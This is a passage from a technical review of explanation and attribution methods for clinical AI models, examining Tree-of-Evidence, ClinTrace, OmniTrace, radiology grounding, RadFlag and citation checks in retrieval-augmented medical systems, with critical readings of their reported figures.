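The predicted risks were poorly calibrated. Their expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted risk and the share of patients who died, was about 0.25 with both the full record and five units. Nnamdi and colleagues trained the predictors to give deaths and survivals equal weight although only 11.5% of patients died, which tends to inflate predicted risks. Finding a set of evidence that reproduces a predicted risk of 0.86 therefore doesn't establish that the patient has an 86% chance of dying.

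### Comparison with LIME, SHAP and concept bottlenecks

LIME hides random combinations of units, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each unit's weight in the linear model is its importance. SHAP estimates a Shapley value for each unit, using the same principle as the Shapley shares for whole types of input. Nnamdi and colleagues kept the units that each method ranked highest and ran the same predictor on them:

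| Units kept | Measure | LIME | SHAP | Tree-of-Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AUROC | 0.564 | 0.764 | 0.783 |
| 1 | Fidelity error | 0.229 | 0.123 | 0.096 |
| 5 | AUROC | 0.695 | 0.801 | 0.800 |
| 5 | Fidelity error | 0.171 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 10 | AUROC | 0.743 | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| 10 | Fidelity error | 0.126 | 0.024 | 0.035 |

Tree-of-Evidence had the lowest fidelity error with one unit, tied with SHAP at five, and had a higher error than SHAP at ten. This contradicts the paper's statement that the method's error was lowest at every size. The score does not penalize exaggerated risks, which may explain why SHAP did better with ten units.

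The search also had an advantage over LIME and SHAP, because its score includes the difference in probability that the fidelity error measures, while LIME and SHAP aren't designed to minimize that error. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, showed that a beam search can beat both methods on sufficiency and comprehensiveness by optimizing those measures directly. On movie-review sentences, its comprehensiveness was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for LIME and 0.61 for SHAP. But when they trained models to rely on words they had planted, the search didn't consistently find those words better than LIME or SHAP. A good score on the measure that a search optimizes is therefore weak evidence that the search finds what the model relies on.

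In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared LIME with random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best one. With the same computing budget, random search had better sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons.

A concept bottleneck model first determines whether each concept on a fixed list, such as low blood pressure, is present, then makes its prediction from those results alone. Nnamdi and colleagues built one with 24 yes-or-no concepts from established clinical scoring systems. Its AUROC for predicting death in hospital was 0.775, compared with 0.800 for Tree-of-Evidence with five units.

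The concept model had a higher AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), at 0.349 compared with 0.310. AUPRC summarizes what share of a model's alarms are correct as it catches more of the deaths, and random guessing would score about 0.115 here. The comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the explanations, because the concept model is a different predictor. Hospitals can't use it to explain a model they already use, and experts have to choose its concepts before training.

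### What the search and the reports contribute

Nnamdi and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. With five units, the results for death in hospital were:

| Version | AUROC | Fidelity error | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 0.800 | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| Without the term for change in probability (λ = 0) | 0.774 | 0.080 | 0.137 |
| Without the penalty for size (μ = 0) | 0.792 | 0.041 | 0.103 |
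| Selector's top five, no search | 0.774 | 0.081 | 0.136 |

Without the term for change in probability, the search did no better than taking the selector's top five units. Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving the search a probability to match. The selector's choices had higher comprehensiveness, meaning that removing them affected the model more than removing the units that the full search chose. An auditor who wants to know what the prediction depended on might prefer the selector's list.

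Removing the penalty for size should have changed nothing, as the paper says, but the reported AUROC fell by almost 0.01. The drop probably comes from variation between runs, so other differences of about this size may also be noise.

Adding radiology reports to the hourly measurements gives only a slightly larger gain. With five units, AUROC was 0.788 for the measurements alone and 0.800 for both types of evidence, the latter with a standard deviation of 0.017 across training runs. However, adding the reports lowered AUPRC from 0.391 to 0.310. The reports alone did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.559.

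These figures don't support a strong claim that the system needs both types of evidence. The predictor adds the logits from the measurements and the reports without adjusting their weights, so the weak signal from the reports may add noise to the stronger one. For a hospital that cares about false alarms, a model that uses only the measurements might be better.

Nnamdi and colleagues designed the search partly for cases where a report changes the meaning of a measurement, but their predictor can't model this because it only adds the logits from the two sources. The search can find hours that matter in combination with other hours, but it can't find interactions between hours and report passages, which the model doesn't compute.

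### Evidence that the search never removes

Nnamdi and colleagues never remove the radiograph findings and electrocardiogram measurements, so that the search can focus on what has changed. But a radiograph taken in intensive care can show something new, such as a lung that has just collapsed. If that finding drove the prediction, the search couldn't select it, and removing the selected units would leave it in the input.

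Comparing the prediction from the full record with the prediction from the background alone would show how much the searchable evidence adds. The published algorithm doesn't include this comparison. It starts with no units but applies the stopping rule only after adding the first one, so it always returns at least one. Even if the background alone gives a confident prediction, the search will still return a unit, such as an hour of vital signs, as the evidence for it.

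### Running a model on incomplete records

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and fidelity error all depend on how a model responds to records with most of the evidence missing. Hase and colleagues argue that these responses can be partly arbitrary, because if a model was not trained on such records, its output may depend on its random starting weights.

To test a remedy, they also trained the model on copies of each text with 50% to 95% of the words hidden. Its accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, but the explanation scores changed greatly. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of their best search method fell from 72.8 to 47.8 percentage points. Much of the original score apparently came from the model's reaction to unfamiliar inputs.

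Nnamdi and colleagues trained their predictors only on complete records, so the same concern applies. Leaving passages out of an average also changes the influence of those that remain, so a single alarming passage counts for more alone than among nine routine ones. Training the predictors on incomplete records as well would make the results easier to trust, but the audit would then apply to the retrained model and not the original.

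A developer could also exploit the difference between complete and incomplete inputs. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a detector to a movie-review classifier. The classifier answered normally when the detector found a complete review. The system reported full confidence in the original answer when the detector found only the selected words, and zero confidence in that answer when it found a review with those words removed.

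This raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for one explanation method, without changing the predictions or explanations for complete reviews. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any of the genuine methods had scored without the trick. A hospital should therefore be cautious about comprehensiveness scores that a vendor supplies for its own model.

### Three patients

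In one of the searches that Nnamdi and colleagues describe, the model predicted a 0.05% risk of death for Patient A, and the search stopped after one hour of measurements, which gave 99.8% confidence in survival. They write that this hour showed acute instability, which would be a strange reason to predict survival. The model may have been just as confident with no measurements.

For Patient B, the model predicted a risk of 0.861. With only eight hours of measurements, it predicted 0.840. The search then added a report passage describing fluid in both lungs, and the prediction fell to 0.833. Adding a second passage did not change it. In this search, the first passage therefore contributed nothing to the high predicted risk, although the paper presents it as the clinical context that grounds the prediction.

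The search probably added the passages only because it hadn't reached the confidence threshold of 0.9. Patient B's full record gave a confidence of 0.861, so the search could reach the threshold only by finding a subset of the evidence that made the risk look higher than the full record did. It found none and continued to the limit of ten units. The passage is a plausible reason for the patient's high risk, but the search results don't indicate that the model used it as one.

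Patient 5 died after the audited model had predicted a low risk. Nnamdi and colleagues had also asked a language model to predict the risk from the same 24 hours of data and mark the hours that supported its prediction. The language model correctly predicted a high risk and pointed to the patient's score of 8 to 10 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from 3 (deeply unconscious) to 15 (fully awake). This was a sound medical reason for predicting a high risk, but it couldn't explain why the audited model had predicted a low one. A hospital that used the language model to explain the audited model's predictions could have given doctors a convincing but false account of how they were made.

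*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that the reasons people give for an answer may not score well on sufficiency or comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues similarly found that, on movie reviews, attention weights agreed more closely than LIME with the words people had marked, but removing the words LIME chose lowered the model's confidence more.

Nnamdi and colleagues go further and conclude that the model ignored Patient 5's coma scores and relied on stable blood oxygen. The search can't establish this, because it selects whole hours, and each hour contains many measurements. The search selected 8 hours and the language model selected 11. The reported overlap of 35.7% means that 5 of the 14 hours selected by either were selected by both. The two models could therefore draw on many of the same hours and still reach opposite conclusions. To find out whether the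 predictor used the coma scores, an auditor would have to change them within those hours without changing the oxygen readings.

### Running out of evidence as a warning sign

When the search reaches its limit without finding a sufficiently confident set, Nnamdi and colleagues call it exhausted. This happened more often when the model wrongly predicted a bad outcome:

| Dataset | Exhausted, correct alarms | Exhausted, false alarms |
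|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 7.2% | 30.2% |
| eICU | 0.3% | 7.3% |

They propose withholding these alarms or sending them to a person. A model they trained with a planted false clue also exhausted the search more often, and they take this as further support for the idea.

The benefit would be modest, because most false alarms would still get through. Suppose a hospital gets 100 correct alarms and 300 false ones. At the MIMIC-IV rates, the rule would withhold about 91 false alarms and 7 correct ones, raising the share of remaining alarms that are correct from 25% to 31%. At the eICU rates, it would withhold about 22 false alarms and almost no correct ones, raising the share to 26%. The reported rates cover only alarms, so they don't show whether exhaustion would help find missed deaths such as Patient 5's.

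Exhaustion may largely reflect the model's confidence. If the full record gives a risk of 0.95, a few units can easily reach 0.9. If it gives 0.6, the search has to find evidence that gives a much higher risk than the full record does. False alarms tend to have lower predicted risks than correct ones, so they would exhaust the search more often even if the selected evidence gave no other sign that they were false. Nnamdi and colleagues don't compare their rule with flagging alarms below a certain probability. An auditor could check whether exhaustion still separates correct from false alarms among patients with similar predicted risks.

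### Models with separate input streams

Nnamdi and colleagues tested the search only on late-fusion models. These models keep the inputs separate, so the system can store the numbers for each report passage and reuse them for every set it tests. This makes the search fast, adding about 13 milliseconds per patient. They say that models whose inputs interact inside the network would need further design work. The search therefore can't yet be used on most intensive-care models, since most of those that Yang and colleagues reviewed use intermediate fusion.

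## Tracing each generated sentence to its source

A doctor who doubts one statement in a generated summary needs to know which part of the record it came from. ClinTrace, Yan and colleagues' method for clinical summaries, links each generated sentence to sentences in the source document and to the image, if there is one. It uses the attention weights the model already calculates while writing, so it requires no retraining or extra runs.

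### From attention weights to citations

ClinTrace first splits the source document into sentences and treats the whole image as one block. As the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of the network produces several sets of attention weights, one for each of its attention heads. ClinTrace averages the weights over all layers and heads. If ā_t(i) is the average weight that token t gives to position i in the input, the token's attention to source S is

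m_t(S) = Σ ā_t(i), added over all positions i in S.

ClinTrace assigns each token to the source with the highest total and records that total as c_t. It then cites every source that received at least a set share of the generated sentence's tokens. It also cites the image if the tokens' average attention to the image reaches a second threshold. The groundedness score φ combines the c_t values, usually by averaging them.

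Take the man with fluid around his left lung from the invented case. Suppose his record contains three sentences and a radiograph, and the model writes "Left fluid has returned." Counting each word as one token, the totals might be:

| Word | "He is short of breath." | "A doctor drained fluid from the left side." | "Some scarring remained." | Radiograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.004 | **0.030** | 0.006 | 0.012 |
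| fluid | 0.003 | **0.034** | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| has | 0.005 | 0.010 | **0.012** | 0.009 |
| returned | 0.006 | **0.014** | 0.008 | 0.011 |

ClinTrace matches three of the four words to the sentence about drainage. With a threshold of half the tokens, that sentence is the only text it cites. Average attention to the radiograph is 0.012, so ClinTrace also cites the radiograph if the image threshold is 0.010. The groundedness score is (0.030 + 0.034 + 0.012 + 0.014)/4 = 0.0225.

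These citations look sensible, but the claim depends on the word "returned", which has one of the lowest totals. If the radiograph showed only scarring, the sentence would be false, but the model could still write it with much the same citations and score. Citing the radiograph also helps a doctor little when the patient has only one, because the citation covers the whole image as a single block and can't show which part supports the sentence.

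Real scores are about this small. In one published example, a sentence about a catheter scored 0.035. Its source had four sentences, so together they received at most 14% of the attention. The rest went to things like the instructions and the text already written.

### Agreement with the reference citations

Yan and colleagues tested ClinTrace on 1,662 doctor–patient dialogues, 257 of which included an image, and 1,603 radiology reports. For the reports, the models summarized the radiologist's written findings without access to the radiograph, so a summary that repeated the radiologist's mistake would count as correct.

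Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced the reference citations by listing the numbered source sentences that each generated sentence drew on. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with those lists. "Q" is Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, and "H" is HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical one.

| Method | Reports, Q / H | Dialogues, Q / H | Image, Q / H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTrace | 92.2 / 97.2 | 88.5 / 94.1 | 82.3 / 80.5 |
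| Self-attribution: ask the model for its sources | 28.5 / 32.6 | 34.1 / 41.9 | 66.2 / 62.1 |
| Similarity of the model's own embeddings | 34.9 / 36.3 | 39.8 / 38.5 | 58.2 / 68.2 |
| Similarity of CLIP embeddings | 31.7 / 33.7 | 37.4 / 33.5 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Random | 27.3 / 28.0 | 31.0 / 30.3 | 43.0 / 48.2 |

Embedding similarity barely beats random choice on text, which is surprising because summaries often reuse words from their sources. The choice of embeddings may explain this. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and Yan and colleagues did not use an encoder designed for comparing sentences until a later test. ClinTrace's lead over a stronger version of this baseline might be much smaller.

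Agreement with Claude's lists also shows only that the citations are plausible, not that the model used the cited sources. Yan and colleagues checked 100 of Claude's judgements by hand and called the agreement consistent with earlier work, but gave no figure.

### Detecting and withholding unsupported sentences

Claude also labelled each generated sentence as supported, partly supported or unsupported by the source. Yan and colleagues call the supported sentences "faithful", meaning only that they match the source. About 38% of each model's sentences were not fully supported.

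For HuatuoGPT, groundedness separated supported sentences from the others with an AUROC of 0.767, almost the same as the 0.764 for similarity to the closest source sentence. For Qwen3, groundedness reached only 0.586, compared with 0.697 for similarity, and that was using the highest c_t in each sentence. With the mean, which worked best for HuatuoGPT, Qwen3's AUROC was 0.518, barely above chance. The researchers picked the best formula for each model using the same results they report, so the 0.767 and 0.586 may both be slightly too high.

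They conclude that medical training makes attention more useful for detecting errors. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. HuatuoGPT builds on Qwen2.5-VL, an older model in the Qwen family, so it differs from Qwen3 in more than its medical training. Testing Qwen2.5-VL before and after that training would be more convincing.

Withholding the 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences with the lowest scores raised the fully supported share of the remaining sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. Out of 3,000 labelled sentences, this would remove 600, including about 108 that were fully supported. About 658 of the 2,400 left would not be fully supported. Withholding 40% raised the supported share to 76.8%, and withholding 60% raised it to 80.4%. For Qwen3, withholding up to 60% raised it only from 62.2% to about 65%.

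A doctor therefore can't treat the remaining sentences as checked, and deleting the withheld sentences could remove something important. Yan and colleagues suggest highlighting the withheld sentences for review instead, which avoids the second problem.

Correct citations don't guarantee a correct sentence either. Only 63% of the HuatuoGPT sentences whose citations matched the reference were supported, compared with 42% of the rest. In one source, the fluid around the right lung had decreased and the fluid around the left was unchanged. Qwen3's summary merged these into "stable or decreased". That sentence scored 0.022, the same as the next one, which was fully supported.

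Groundedness scores may also partly reflect a sentence's position in the summary. In the summary of a dialogue about a skin condition, the scores fell steadily from 0.027 to 0.016, and the last sentence gave polycystic ovary syndrome as the cause, which neither speaker had mentioned. The low final score could reflect this unsupported claim, but it could also reflect the sentence's position, since Yan and colleagues note that attention to the source tends to weaken as a summary gets longer. An auditor should check whether groundedness does better than flagging the final sentences. The four published examples can't settle this because they all use Qwen3 with the mean score, the combination that performed close to chance overall.

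### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which processes text word by word. They compared each word's attention weight with how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. On hospital discharge summaries labelled for diabetes, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

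Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either is misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, whereas a real model calculates them using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but their weights differed less from the originals than Jain and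 Wallace's had.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights were useful to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes task, that network had an F1 score of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights. On a second task, about types of anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931). They conclude that attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one.

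*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention for this purpose when other methods, such as gradient-based ones, are designed to measure each input's importance.

These experiments don't transfer directly to ClinTrace, because its models have many layers of attention. But the extra layers also mix information from earlier positions into the numbers at later ones, so a model can attend to one sentence and pick up the content of another. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their citations are correlational, so showing that a sentence depended on a cited source still requires changing or hiding that source.

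### Testing attention by hiding the sources

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which shares its first author with the ClinTrace study, runs this test. It traces generated sentences to text passages, images, and seconds of audio or video. The method uses only the last third of the model's layers and, instead of taking the vote, sums the attention each source receives from all the sentence's tokens. It labels a source as evidence if its total is at least 1.5 times the average for the other sources of the same type.

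To test the labels, the researchers keep the model's response fixed and replace the top-ranked sources with blank text or black images. They measure how much less probable the response becomes, then subtract the effect of replacing the same number of random sources to get what they call the lift.

One experiment used 400 questions about long documents, each with 15 passages and images. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the two top-ranked sources lowered the average log-probability of a token by 0.423, which reduced the typical token's probability to 66% of its original value. Hiding two random sources lowered the average log-probability by 0.076, which reduced the typical token's probability to 93% of its original value.

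| Method | Extra runs per question | Lift, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Lift, MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniTrace | 0 | 0.351 | 0.105 |
| OmniTrace with trained weights | 0 | 0.374 | 0.432 |
| Embedding similarity | 0 | 0.216 | 0.248 |
| Self-citation | 1 | 0.184 | 0.267 |
| Leave-one-out: hide each source in turn | 16 | 0.368 | 0.451 |

On Qwen2.5-Omni, attention identified influential sources almost as well as leave-one-out, which hides each source in turn. On MiniCPM-o, the same settings did less than a quarter as well as leave-one-out and worse than embedding similarity. Giving each attention head its own weight, learned from experiments that hid sources, closed most of the gap. An auditor therefore can't assume that an attention method developed on one model will work on another, and should run leave-one-out on a sample of cases for each model. Yan and colleagues did not run this test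 for ClinTrace.

The results also show why agreement with a judge is a poor substitute for this test. On Qwen2.5-Omni's documents, OmniTrace agreed more closely than leave-one-out with the evidence people had marked (AUROC 0.83 versus 0.72), even though leave-one-out directly measures the effect of each source.

Adding up attention gives long sources an advantage. OmniTrace's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with source length, compared with only 0.09 for the effects measured by leave-one-out. Dividing the scores by length overcorrected, giving a correlation of −0.60. ClinTrace also adds up attention within each source, so it may favour long sentences and images.

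Self-citation was unreliable in a different way. When Yan, Guo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni to cite the parts of an audio clip it had used, 120 responses contained a time span, and 32 of those repeated the example span from the instructions. The model's accuracy on video questions also fell from 72.3% to 55.3% when it had to cite its sources.

The study gives some support to groundedness scores. The more attention a sentence paid to the document's sources, the more its probability tended to fall when the researchers hid them (a correlation of 0.60). But a sentence can depend heavily on a source and still misstate it, and low attention flagged wrong answers for only one model, and only on audio.

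### Linking report phrases to regions of the image

OmniTrace can identify which image a sentence drew on, but neither it nor ClinTrace can identify which part of the image. Some report generators produce locations along with the text. *MAIRA-2* (2024) describes one that writes findings with boxes marking where they are on the radiograph.

The usual test of a box is its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the reference box divided by the total area the two cover. Two boxes of equal size that share 60% of their area have an IoU of 0.6/1.4 = 0.43, which is below the 0.5 threshold used in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). RadFact, a scoring method described in *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025), first uses a language model to check whether the reference report supports each generated sentence. It then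 checks whether the supported sentences have the right location.

Training can improve these scores. In *CURE*, Messina, Villa and colleagues (2026) trained a model more often on the kinds of examples it handled badly. They report that IoU rose by 0.35 and hallucinations (statements that the evidence doesn't support) fell by 18.6%.

However, a well-placed box doesn't show that the sentence came from the image. The model could write a likely finding without using the image, then mark where such a finding usually appears. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and Subramanian in which a model had to continue a report from its opening text. The more text the model received, the less it mattered whether the radiograph was real or blank. Later sentences apparently rely more on earlier ones, so one invented finding could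 lead to others.

Yang, Chen and colleagues designed RadCarve to avoid this. The system first chooses sets of anatomical regions, such as the lower zones of both lungs, then writes text for each set independently. Using sets matters because 85.2% of those in the training data contain at least two regions.

RadCarve and two earlier systems were tested on 31,271 radiographs. The test paired each generated piece of text with a reference piece by comparing the texts, then checked whether their image regions matched. RadCarve's F1 score was 0.451, compared with 0.185 and 0.089 for the earlier systems. Only 42% of the pieces RadCarve produced had the right regions by this test, so a doctor who followed its links would often look in the wrong place. The reference links are also imperfect because software created them.

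RadCarve's design also doesn't guarantee that the text depends only on the chosen regions. The text generator receives features from those regions and a summary of the whole set, but the component that builds the summary can access the entire image. An auditor would still have to run an occlusion test on each region.

### Comparing repeated reports

An auditor without access to attention weights can ask the model to write the same report several times. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) generates one main report and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes the output more varied. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence in the main report, and the method flags sentences with too little support. For the report generator MedVersa, it flagged sentences that fewer than six of the ten reports supported.

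The researchers chose the threshold using 300 reports, aiming to keep wrongly flagged sentences to about 5%. On another 208 reports from MedVersa, the method flagged 201 sentences, of which 147 (73%) were hallucinations. It caught only 28% of all the hallucinations in those reports. Results for a second generator, RaDialog, were similar, at 71% and 24%.

Flags were more useful for finding bad reports. The 57 MedVersa reports with at least two flagged sentences averaged 4.2 hallucinations, while the other 151 averaged 1.9. Deleting the flagged sentences made little difference to overall report quality.

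The method worked best on sentences about devices and bones. Among sentences about the lungs, their lining and the heart, it flagged about as many correct ones as false ones. These areas are central to a chest radiograph report, so the overall precision of 73% would mislead a hospital mainly concerned with them.

GPT-4 both counted the supporting reports and flagged which sentences were hallucinations, so its mistakes could make the results look better than they were. Three clinicians labelled 547 sentences as a check, and GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 84%. Of the 226 sentences the clinicians judged unsupported, GPT-4 marked 47 as supported.

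A related method, discrete semantic entropy, groups a model's repeated answers to a question by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the groups. The entropy is 0 if ten answers all mean the same thing and 1 bit if they split evenly between two meanings. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) applies the method to radiology. Like RadFlag, the method needs only the model's outputs.

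Both methods assume that a model's answers vary more when it is wrong. A model that said Yes to every question, as LLaVA-Med did in the radiograph audit, would have an entropy of zero no matter how many mistakes it made. Groundedness scores avoid this weakness because they measure attention to the source, not consistency.

Flagging sentences also can't reveal a finding that the report leaves out. *ReXTrust* (2024), which presents a detector that uses the model's internals, counts critical omissions as hallucinations because they can be just as dangerous to patients. RadFlag's extra reports might help catch omissions. If eight of the ten mentioned a collapsed lung and the main report didn't, a radiologist should look at the image again. Zhang and colleagues leave detecting omissions to future work.

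## Retrieving outside evidence and checking that it supports the decision

A doctor deciding whether to sample the fluid around the man's left lung needs a guideline or a study as well as the patient's record. Some systems search for such sources while they handle the case. This is called retrieval at inference, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) when the model writes its answer from what the search finds.

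Developers usually cut the documents into passages and compute an embedding for each. The system fetches the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's and gives them to the model or shows them to the doctor. Some systems also fetch the records of similar past patients. Developers can update the collection without retraining the model.

### Evidence fetched before and after the decision

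A passage can influence a decision only if the model receives it before deciding. If a system recommends a needle biopsy and then looks for a guideline that supports it, the guideline wasn't a reason for the recommendation. The guideline may still help a doctor check the decision, but the system should label it as found afterwards. An auditor can determine the order from the code or the search logs.

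Searching for evidence after the model has decided also tends to turn up support for its decision, because a search for "needle sample" will mostly find passages that recommend one. The auditor should search for the opposite recommendation too and see whether the collection supports it equally well.

Fetching a passage doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. The model may give an answer it learned in training and then cite whichever passage looks closest. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization. They distinguish a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which the model relied on. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

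### Checking each claim against its citation

To check correctness, the auditor splits the answer into claims that could be true or false separately. For each claim, the auditor finds the cited passage and judges whether it supports all of the claim, part of it or none. Two percentages summarize the results:

- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

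Suppose a model gives the following advice about the man with fluid around his lung. The sources are invented too.

| Claim | Cited source and its content | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The fluid needs a needle sample. | Guideline A and Review B both recommend this for unexplained fluid on one side. | Yes |
| Ultrasound should guide the needle. | Guideline A recommends this. Study C is about antibiotics. | Yes, by A only |
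| Sampling makes the lung collapse in 1% of patients. | Study D gives a rate of 6%. | No |
| Fluid that returns on one side can be a sign of cancer. | None | No |
| A long-term drain is suitable because the fluid has returned. | Guideline E recommends one for returning fluid caused by cancer. | Partly |

Three of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 50%. The citations fully support two of the five claims, so recall is 40%. But a judge who overlooked the condition in Guideline E would count the claim about the drain as supported, which would raise precision to 67% and recall to 60%. The auditor should therefore report how the judges treated partial support.

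Neither percentage measures whether a claim is true. The claim about cancer, for example, is correct but has no citation. The percentages also don't penalize omissions, so a model could score 100% on both by writing only one well-sourced sentence.

SourceCheckup, a system from Stanford researchers, automates the procedure. It generates medical questions, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements and checks every statement against the sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors: GenAI and Erroneous Medical References* describes a test of five leading models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a later paper that discusses these results, notes that working links didn't ensure that the sources fully supported the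 answer, even when the model used retrieval.

SourceCheckup uses a language model as the judge. Stanford HAI reports that this judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. A judge no more accurate than a single doctor could get this result, because a consensus cancels out some individual mistakes. If three doctors and the judge each get 90% of cases right and make independent errors, any two doctors will agree 82% of the time, but the judge will agree with the doctors' majority 88% of the time.

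Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, also report that their evaluation of citations in medical answers correlated well with experts' annotations.

The search is often the weak point. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts made 30,800 annotations judging whether retrieved passages were relevant. The top passages were often irrelevant, and together they covered only 33% of the statements that a correct answer had to contain. Coverage fell by nearly 10% after the models chose which passages to use. With sources this incomplete, a model can get high citation recall only by leaving out much of what the doctor needs, so an auditor should also measure coverage.

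### Removing or replacing the evidence

A model could have perfect citation precision and recall even if it had ignored every source. To test dependence, the auditor keeps the patient's data and the question the same and changes the retrieved passages:

- Remove the passages. If the decision changes, it depended on them. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored them or may have already known what they contained.
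- Replace them with other sound sources that support the same recommendation. The decision should stay the same.
- Replace them with similar passages that support a different recommendation. A decision that relied on their content should change.

If 40 of 100 decisions change when the new passages support a different recommendation, and 10 change when they support the same one, the difference of 30 percentage points estimates the effect of the content, much as the swap premium does for radiographs. The auditor has to stop the system from searching again during the test, because it could otherwise retrieve the original guideline. A large effect isn't always good, since a model that follows any altered guideline would be easy to mislead.

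A separate test checks whether the *citation* follows the evidence. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a model five passages and asked who played the Joker in a Batman film. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still available.

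On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims. On a fourth set, based on web pages, it moved for 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct final answers. Two had broadly similar rates, and the third, R-Search, was worse on every set, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Rewarding correct answers evidently didn't teach the models to cite more faithfully, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more.

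The study also shows why such tests need a control. The researchers added the four words to a passage that all the answers had already cited for another sentence. After the change, 79% to 90% of the answers cited it, so a high rate alone doesn't show that the added words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues reported their rates without subtracting a control, and the 57% may therefore include some citations that the added words didn't cause.

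Khan and Bhuyan say the moved citations point to sources that the model did not use. However, the added words put part of the answer into the cartoon summary, so the model may have used them. The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a source, but only removing the article about Ledger would show whether the answer depended on that article. The questions were also general and the models fairly small, so the rates may differ for medical systems.

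### Visual evidence in CARE

Some systems gather extra evidence from the patient's own image before answering. *CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits this work between three models. The first identifies from the question which structures or findings to look for. The second outlines them on the image. The third answers the question using the full image and one of three kinds of added evidence: an enlarged crop of the region, a mask marking its position, or a mask covering the whole image. The whole-image mask gives no location and is meant for questions such as what type of scan this is.

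CARE discards an outline if its confidence is below 70%. The confidence depends on how close the model's probability for each pixel is to 0 or 1, so a sharp outline around the wrong structure would pass.

In the basic version, the answering model runs once with each kind of evidence and the majority answer wins. In another version, GPT-5 chooses the evidence and reviews the answer. Du and colleagues measured average accuracy on four medical benchmarks:

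| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained without added evidence | 72.4% |
| Trained with all three kinds of evidence | 74.9% |
| Same, with GPT-5 choosing the evidence | 74.8% |
| Same, with GPT-5 also reviewing the answer | 77.5% |

Much of the 2.5-point gain in the second row may come from the training rather than from using the evidence to answer. In another of the team's experiments, the trained model scored 74.9% when it always received the enlarged crop and 74.0% when it always received the whole-image mask. Removing the location therefore lowered the score by only 0.9 points, and the model still did 1.6 points better than the version trained without added evidence. An auditor could check this explanation by comparing the two runs question by question, as in a text-only control.

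Replacing the outlining model had a larger effect. With BiomedParse, an existing model that did much worse at outlining structures on CT scans, the full system's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 74.1%. This is better evidence that the outlines matter, but better outlines didn't always lead to more accurate answers. When GPT-5 named the structures to look for, the outlines matched the reference better than those from one of the team's own weaker versions (an overlap score of 50.5 versus 37.0), yet the answers were less accurate (72.7% versus 74.2%).

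The gain from the review is also hard to attribute to the evidence, because GPT-5 checks whether the model's reasoning matches its answer and can substitute its own answer if they disagree. The review corrected 4.84% of answers and changed 3.05% from right to wrong. A consistent explanation based on the wrong region could still pass.

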